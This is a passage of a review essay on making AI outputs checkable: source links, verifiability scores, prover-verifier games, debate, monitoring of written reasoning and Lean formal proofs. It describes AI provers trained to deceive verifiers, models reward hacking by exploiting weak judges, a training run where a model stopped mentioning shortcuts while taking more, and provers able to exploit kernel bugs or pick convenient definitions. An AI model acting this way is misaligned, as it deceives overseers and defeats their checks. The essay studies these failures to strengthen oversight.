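In Kim and colleagues' study, when the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Across all answers, people who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Even among them, nearly two thirds went along with the wrong answer, although the researchers had found that the linked pages were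 relevant and generally accurate. Providing sources therefore did not ensure that people opened them or used them to find the error.

People read much more when the evidence is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could open two short documents without leaving the page, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

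Without an explanation from the AI, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 57% when it explained its verdict and 55% when it explained why it was uncertain. Yet explanations did not significantly increase participants' use of wrong verdicts. They used 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. One possible reason is that the explanations discussed specific passages from the documents, so people who skipped the documents still saw some of the evidence.

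These results are more encouraging than those of Kim and colleagues, but they don't prove that the documents prevented over-reliance. Every group had access to the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. Participants could also reject a wrong verdict easily, because they only had to say they would do more research, not actually do it.

The documents could also persuade people for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess which documents were trustworthy. They often treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although they couldn't see where the numbers came from.

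## Training language models to write answers a weaker checker can judge

In the experiments so far, people had to work with whatever explanation or source an AI system gave them. Developers could instead train a model to write answers that are easier to check. This would be most valuable where the model is more capable than its reviewer, because the reviewer can't redo the work. It is also risky, because a model trained to satisfy a checker may learn to write answers that only look correct.

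### A score for justifications

A developer who wants checkable answers needs a way to measure how checkable they are. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a balanced score for "error verifiability", meaning how well a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Counting how often readers judge answers correctly doesn't work, because if a model is right on 90% of questions, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly without catching a single error.

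To calculate the score, a judge first sees only the question and the answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. These verdicts divide the answers into four cells: wrong answers accepted, wrong answers rejected, right answers accepted and right answers rejected. A judge then sees the justification too and gives a new verdict. The score is the share of new verdicts that are correct in each cell, averaged over the four cells with equal weight regardless of their size.

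A reader who accepts everything is never correct in the two cells of wrong answers and always correct in the two cells of right ones, which gives

(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5,

whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10%. Rejecting everything also gives 0.5, and so does ignoring the justification and repeating the earlier verdict. The reviewer in the earlier numerical example, who accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, would score about 0.68 if those rates held in every cell. With checkable outputs, the same reviewer would score 0.95.

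Zhu and colleagues ran a small study with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged 16 answers from a pool of 40 answers to competition-style problems, eight with the model's reasoning and eight without it. The students were right in 127 of 152 verdicts (83.6%) without the reasoning and 123 of 152 (80.9%) with it, so the reasoning may have made no difference. The students could apparently judge most of the answers by themselves, so the reasoning could help little.

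For everything else, the researchers used three small AI models as judges. On the 40 problems, these judges agreed only moderately with the students, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judges could also think briefly before judging an answer without a justification, but not before judging it with one. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for showing how much a justification helps, and they are only indirect evidence about people.

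### Wrong answers after preference training

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. Such models first learn to imitate example answers, then learn in preference training to produce the kind of answer a judge prefers when comparing two. The table shows how often the AI judges were correct about Tulu's answers to grade-school maths problems before and after preference training, and how often a reader who accepts every answer would be correct.

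| Answer | Verdict without justification | Reader who accepts everything | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right | Rejected | 1 | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepted | 1 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Average (the score) | | 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Preference training raised the model's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%, but the judges caught a smaller share of the errors that remained. Across both models and four sets of questions, judges got worse at recognising wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons. The judges' overall score fell only on grade-school maths, because on the other sets they got better at recognising right answers.

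Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent, which removes cues that would have helped a judge spot the wrong ones. Another possible explanation is that a better model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions, where a judge would struggle however the answer reads. Separating the two explanations would require comparing polished and clumsy versions of the same wrong answers.

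Another of their experiments comes close to this. They had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or more concisely, without changing the answer. On grade-school maths, all three styles lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to 0.080. On harder maths problems, the effects were small and mixed. So changing the style alone can apparently make answers harder to judge, but probably not on every kind of problem.

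More accurate models often scored lower too. On grade-school maths, OLMo 2 was right on 75.4% of questions and scored 0.760, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right on 95.9% and scored 0.569. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on the harder maths problems, where it was right 90.3% of the time and had the best score of seven models, 0.833.

DeepSeek-V3's low score doesn't make it riskier than OLMo 2. If each model's wrong answers divide evenly between the two cells, the judges accept about 83% of DeepSeek-V3's errors and 40% of OLMo 2's. But DeepSeek-V3 makes so few errors that only about 3.4 wrong answers get through per 100 questions, against 10 for OLMo 2. Without review, 4.1 of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers would get through, so its low rate comes almost entirely from the model's accuracy. An organisation that can accept 4.1 errors per 100 might reasonably drop the review, while one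 that needs a much lower rate will get little help from it.

Only two of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tried consistently raised the score, and both added information missing from the original justification. For maths, a model compares the answer with several other answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to show where they disagree. This raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083 but had no consistent effect on factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim, and the rewritten justification has a note beside every claim that the stronger model found false or could not verify. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086. Making the model sound less sure when its confidence was low typically added less than 0.02, because its confidence often did not indicate when it was wrong.

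The notes on factual claims are another AI system's verdicts, and the reader has to trust that system, so the notes don't make an answer independently checkable. When Jain and colleagues showed people an AI system's reasoning and verdicts, people followed incorrect verdicts as well as correct ones.

### Training against a small verifier

Rewriting can improve a justification afterwards, but it would be better if the model wrote checkable answers in the first place. Prover-verifier games are meant to train models to do this. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested them on grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Their models, from the GPT-4 family, are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because people judged the results.

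OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) begins with a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

In the game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions. A small model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The game proceeds in rounds:

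1. The prover writes many solutions, some of them wrong. The researchers know the right answers, and they train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They then train the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. The deceptive prover, which they call "sneaky", earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
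3. They add the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training material and start again, so the old tricks stop working.

An example from OpenAI shows how the deceptions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the deceptive prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, got 15 for Shawna's age, and correctly calculated that 5 × 15 is 75. A reader can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but has to go back to the question to catch the second.

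The game is meant to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real models only approximate this. A trained verifier is known to resist only the attacks that somebody has tried, unlike a program that checks formal proofs, which is sound by design.

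The verifier also has to be the right size. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated into empty phrases. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

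The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 verdicts. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, even though the trained model solved many more problems. The researchers had not trained the prover on human verdicts, so the qualities that helped the small verifier evidently helped people too.

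The main test left out the deceptive prover, so all the wrong solutions in it were honest mistakes. The human evidence on deliberate deception comes from a pilot with ten people. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. They got worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors as the model's training went on. If that result holds up, the training makes a model's answers easier to check when it plays the helpful role but harder to check when it plays the deceptive one. A reviewer used to clear, reliable solutions would then have trouble noticing a clear but deceptive one.

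Training for checkability also limited accuracy. The game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for training for correct answers alone.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the job between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model, the solver, is trained only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. A deceptive translator plays against the verifier as before. On 1,024 test problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary game.

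The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee point out that their version of the ordinary game did not let the model reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain that game's poor result. They also used small, old models and did not test the translations on people, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured.

A translation needn't accurately describe how the solver found its answer. A reviewer can still check that answer, but can't tell from the translation whether the solver's method will work on the next problem.

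Both versions of the game need training questions with known answers. Developers can find plenty of these in school mathematics, but not in much of the work where reviewers most need help. For that work, they would have to hope that a model trained on questions with known answers also writes checkable solutions to questions without them, which neither experiment tested.

### Debate about a single step

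A verifier in these games has to find the flaw in a solution by itself. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model as capable as the first looks for the flaw, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which model is right.

A long sum shows why this could save the judge so much work. Suppose one model, the claimant, states the total of 1,024 numbers, and another, the critic, disputes it. The claimant must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too. The critic picks a wrong one, and the claimant divides that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023, and a claimant with a wrong total loses.

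*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a computer program might go. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The claimant traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses code from a shared library. The claimant cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the working system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

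*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies mathematically how many bits of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right decision. It finds that very few are enough, even for complex tasks. The result assumes that the debaters play well.

A critic may know that a claim is false without being able to find the false step. For example, a claimant might say that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes that neither model can find. The claimant splits this into two claims, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the range where a factor could be and that it has none in the upper half. The critic can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the two claims is false. But it can't tell which without finding a factor, so it has to guess each time the claimant divides the range. After hundreds of guesses,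 the dispute almost certainly ends on a candidate that doesn't divide the number, and the claimant wins even though its original claim was false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments. An earlier protocol avoids the problem by requiring the claimant to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a program, the claimant would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up much of what makes debate attractive.

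In their new protocol, the critic becomes an estimator, which gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false step. The claimant, now called the prover, has to choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither model can locate a mistake, the estimator wins. In the example, the estimator could give both claims a probability of one half. One of them is true, so its probability is too low, but the prover doesn't know which one either.

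With this change, the estimator can, on average, defeat a false argument using about as much computation as the prover. But it can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the estimator rates each 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%, and the prover can hardly show that 99% is a serious underestimate.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of unstable arguments anyway when the steps rest on imprecise human judgement. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which is the safer mistake for an overseer. The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because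 of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version is from July 2026.

### Debates before human and AI judges

Experiments with human judges have mostly tested a simpler form of debate, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers over a few turns and don't have to narrow the dispute to a step the judge can check. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier work with AI advisers in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

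In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. The difference was larger among people who already held mainstream views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points, so the adviser persuaded some of them to give up correct beliefs.

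Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. They arranged the groups so that about half started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

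The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the percentages imply a group of only 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing and did not end clearly above it. By a rough calculation, chance could also explain the difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy. The result is still more encouraging than that of Jain and colleagues, whose one-turn debate did not help people.

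Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues had small groups vote after the debate and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confident verdicts were more often right, with 75% correct among the roughly 28% in which people were most confident.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several other models showed no clear change. This matters for oversight because developers would like to replace human judges, who are slow and expensive, with AI judges.

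None of these results would justify letting a judge approve important outputs based on a debate. Even in the best result for human judges, 75% accuracy, one verdict in four was wrong. The results don't refute the theory either, because the judges heard competing arguments but never got down to one step that they could settle themselves.

Debate could still be useful in training. A model learns from many thousands of verdicts, so a judge who is only somewhat better than chance can steer it in the right direction, as long as the model can't exploit the judge's mistakes. Exploiting them would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in ways its developers did not intend.

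In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with rewards from a smaller model, Flash Lite. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge worked alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy began to fall, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic criticised each solution first, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

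Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained directly on the known answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early trials, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every dispute, because the judge favored long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but explaining a complicated flaw may take more. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training would probably lead models to exploit the judge by default. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious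 objections.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Kenton and colleagues could detect reward hacking because they knew the answers to the maths problems. When developers don't have the answers, they can look for signs of reward hacking in the reasoning that many models write before answering. This reasoning may explicitly describe a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.

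In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described what can happen when training acts directly on this reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). To estimate the effect, Google examined an existing small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

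The problem had grown, although anyone counting mentions of shortcuts would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

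The likely explanation is that a model under such pressure can keep the reward from shortcuts by no longer mentioning them, whereas it would lose that reward if it stopped taking them. The same incentive exists whenever developers reward text for looking acceptable to a reader who can't check the work behind it. A certificate avoids this problem, because the only way to produce two factors of 8051 that pass the multiplication check is to find real factors. Written reasoning can still help overseers find problems, but only the solutions themselves showed that the shortcuts had become more common.

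## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A formal proof can make almost any exactly stated mathematical claim easy to check. It is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. A reviewer can then accept the theorem without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. Such proofs are the strongest case for relaxing oversight of outputs that people can check, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce them for famous problems.

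### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis together with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in a certain position. Trying all the settings can take 2ⁿ attempts.

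Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, it states that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2ᶜⁿ. A better algorithm might slow the growth in running time, but the time would still double each time the problem grew by some fixed number of variables.

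In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is at most a constant times

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when *n* is 2^64 and still 0.31 when *n* is 2^1024. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

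The result therefore doesn't speed up any real computation, but it matters a great deal for theory. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Their conclusions may still be true, but that assumption no longer supports them.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

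### How Lean checks a proof

The check has five parts:

1. Someone writes the formal statement, which consists of the claim and a definition of everything it mentions. For the hypothesis, this includes what counts as a 3-SAT problem, a computer and a unit of time.
2. The prover, which may be a person or an AI system, writes a proof. Lean expands it into a proof object, a complete derivation that leaves no step to the reader.
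3. The kernel, a small program, goes through the proof object and works out which statement it proves. It accepts the proof only if this matches the formal statement.
4. Lean lists the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof relies on without proving them. Anyone could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom, so a reviewer compares the list with the axioms that mathematicians normally allow.
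5. The reviewer looks for unfinished steps. Lean users can write "sorry" where a proof is missing and fill the gap later. Lean then treats the missing step as an assumption, which shows up in the list of axioms.

A tool called Comparator automates much of this. It takes the statement from a file the reviewer trusts and the proof from one the reviewer does not. The example settings on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, permit only three standard axioms. Lean's reference manual calls Comparator the gold standard, because a malicious proof file could otherwise change how Lean interprets the statement.

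The reviewer doesn't have to trust the software that found the proof, however complex it is. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, that software has to produce something the kernel can check. The kernel's result depends only on the proof object, so it is the same whether a model found the proof through a clever idea, by searching millions of combinations, or while trying to deceive its users. In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, by contrast, a deceptive prover could exploit the trained verifier's mistakes.

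Computer-checked proofs also leave people much less to read. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone who wants to check the translation into Lean needs to read twelve formal statements rather than 249 pages of mathematics. Three months earlier, an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and the company sent the proof privately to mathematicians, who checked it themselves.

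Producing a formal proof used to take people a lot of work. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) uses case studies to argue that authors could often manage it anyway. AI systems can now do much of this work. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Reading the result at one line per second without a break would take 150 days.

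### Bugs in the kernel

The prover's honesty is irrelevant only if the kernel works correctly. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it although it was invalid. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. Another user, Kiran Gopinathan, isolated the fault three days later, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

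Lean users are supposed to guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker. The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main such checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

An honest mistake would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but someone searching for bugs might find a way to do it. A prover's intentions and skill therefore matter again wherever the checkers are faulty. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, although he had not yet seen an agent exploit one in Lean without being asked to.

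Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one, called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Lean users ran con-leche on it.

### A true theorem about the wrong thing

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean and defines a prime as a number that is divisible by 1 and itself, forgetting the word "only":

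```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := 1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (big : n > 2) (even : 2 ∣ n) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, ⟨Nat.one_dvd 2, Nat.dvd_refl 2⟩,
    ⟨Nat.one_dvd _, Nat.dvd_refl _⟩, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the definition, in which the vertical bar means "divides". The next two lines state the conjecture, and the last two prove it. Every number is divisible by 1 and itself, so under this definition every number is prime, and 2 and *n* − 2 always add up to *n*. The proof has no unfinished steps and needs no unusual axioms. Checking the proof with more kernels wouldn't help, because the theorem is true but isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

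A reviewer could find this mistake by reading the first line or by testing the definition, for instance by asking Lean to prove that 4 is not prime, which is impossible under this definition. The risk of such mistakes is lower when a statement uses definitions from Lean's shared mathematical library, which many people have read and used, than when the prover writes new ones.

An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may have an incentive to choose definitions that make a theorem easy to prove. Someone other than the prover should therefore write the formal statement. If the prover does write it, a person has to read it with some suspicion.

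### Mismatches in practice

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that people should run some tests before they believe such a claim about AI-written code. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland reports using four questions from that post to check 26 of its own Lean files. It checked whether each file proves what the website claims, still runs, uses only the stated axioms, and is accepted by a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files prove, which running more kernels could not have revealed.

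A more prominent case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that the equations sometimes predict an infinite speed. When OpenAI announced it in September 2026, Scientific American reported that the check in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean proof with the written one and finds that they do not correspond. It also gives several other examples of AI systems mistranslating statements and proofs into Lean.

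If the formal statement expresses the problem correctly, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the paper's proof is different. But the Lean proof then gives no assurance that the paper's argument works, and mathematicians will read and build on the paper. "The proof is checked in Lean" can therefore mean either that the theorem holds or that the published argument is sound, and the second claim needs much more checking.

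Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, as faithful translation would require. They classify this task as harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Checking translations against their originals therefore cannot be fully automated for all texts, though a person can still read one short statement and see that it is translated correctly.

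There isn't yet much evidence on how often formal checking prevents errors in AI-written mathematics. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% came with Lean code. The Xena Project reports that OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. If retractions were unrelated to Lean code, all three papers would lack it about one time in six, so this could easily be chance.

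### What people still had to do for the hypothesis

OpenAI's Lean proof gives a somewhat slower running time than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, but the result still refutes the hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes what reviewers had to establish for themselves, including whether the formal statement describes ordinary 3-SAT and whether the definitions of the machine and its running time express the intended bound.

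Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement a day after the release and, without judging the proof, found that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound. For Anthropic's result, AI models compared the Lean proof with the paper. Novaknown quotes Anthropic as warning that no machine checks whether the file with the formal statement matches the paper, and explaining that it kept this file short so that a reader could check. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

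A second gap was that both Lean proofs count steps on an idealized machine, while the papers give running times for an ordinary computer. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported on November 6 that he had closed this gap for both proofs, using AI agents to write most of the connecting argument. The gap probably never put the refutation itself in doubt, because OpenAI's machine works on a tape, and an ordinary computer can imitate such a machine with little loss of speed.

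The remaining question was whether the hypothesis as written in Lean matches the one in textbooks. Toledo describes the answer as "a reading, not a theorem". The reading is short, but the reader must know complexity theory, so formal checking reduced the depth of review needed much more than the expertise.

Experts accepted the result quickly. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog he shares with Gasarch that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. By then he knew of Anthropic's separate proof and of two simpler versions by other researchers, so it is hard to tell how much the Lean check influenced him. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who are examining the proof with Ryan Williams, had given no verdict by late November.

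Expert review without a kernel has its own failures. László Babai's fast method for comparing networks, which he announced in 2015, stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. (Babai then repaired the proof.)

### Correctness without understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected in September 2026 to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* by Terence Tao and others, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

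A person can check a proof without understanding it. *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes how Fortnow, as a graduate student in 1985, spent many hours on a difficult handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. A proof assistant's kernel checks proofs much more reliably than a student, but it leaves its users with just as little intuition.

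The refutation of the hypothesis began in a similar state. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it mainly AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts raw research data and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

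One reply to the Fields medallists is that correctness and understanding are separate goals, and that a kernel can check correctness without harming understanding. Mathematicians have always accepted some results they didn't understand. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several landmark proofs in his own field and trusted their authors and other people who he hoped had read them. A kernel gives him a better reason to believe such results. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), he hoped automatic checking would let referees spend less time on the steps of a proof and more on whether the work deserves publication.

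Mathematicians may spend less effort confirming proofs but no less effort on mathematics overall, because they still need to understand the proofs and build on them. Something like this is already happening. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, notes that Tao published a "digestion" of a proof of Sendov's conjecture, a problem about polynomials. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, writing about an earlier OpenAI proof, said people still had a vital role in digesting and improving it and exploring its consequences. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, passes on guidelines in which theorists urge departments to consider at most three recent works by each job candidate and to test how well the candidate understands them.

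The reply is convincing for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. It doesn't answer the medallists' worry about what the companies' race does to mathematics, since a proof that nobody has time to digest adds little to anyone's understanding. The reply also separates truth from understanding too sharply, because understanding a proof can reveal a mistake in the definitions. Any mathematician who understood a two-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture would immediately suspect such a mistake. If the same mistake lay behind 13 million lines that nobody had read, only a careful look at the statement would expose it.

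### Questions with no formal statement

Most mathematical questions have exact statements, so formal checking could eventually cover nearly all of mathematics. OpenAI tried ten research problems without formal checking in early 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. AI systems can now do most of the translation of proofs into formal language, so for similar problems an expert may need to read only the formal statement.

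The hope is that people in other fields could also write down formally what they want from an answer and have a kernel check a proof that the answer meets those requirements. This works best where the answer follows from fixed rules, as in the design of a computer program. For example, if someone had written the tax code in Lean, an AI system that prepared a tax return could prove that the amount due follows from the rules and the figures entered. A tax officer would then not need to repeat the calculation, even for a very complicated return.

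But the proof would not show that the receipts are real, because it takes the figures as given, or that the Lean version of the tax code matches the law. The second gap is the Goldbach problem on a larger scale, since a tax code runs to thousands of pages and courts disagree about what parts of it mean. An expert can read twelve mathematical statements in an afternoon, but might need years to confirm a translation of the tax code. The effort could still be worthwhile if millions of returns relied on the same translation. For a single legal opinion, writing and checking the formal statement would probably take longer than doing the work by hand, so the opinion would not be independently checkable.

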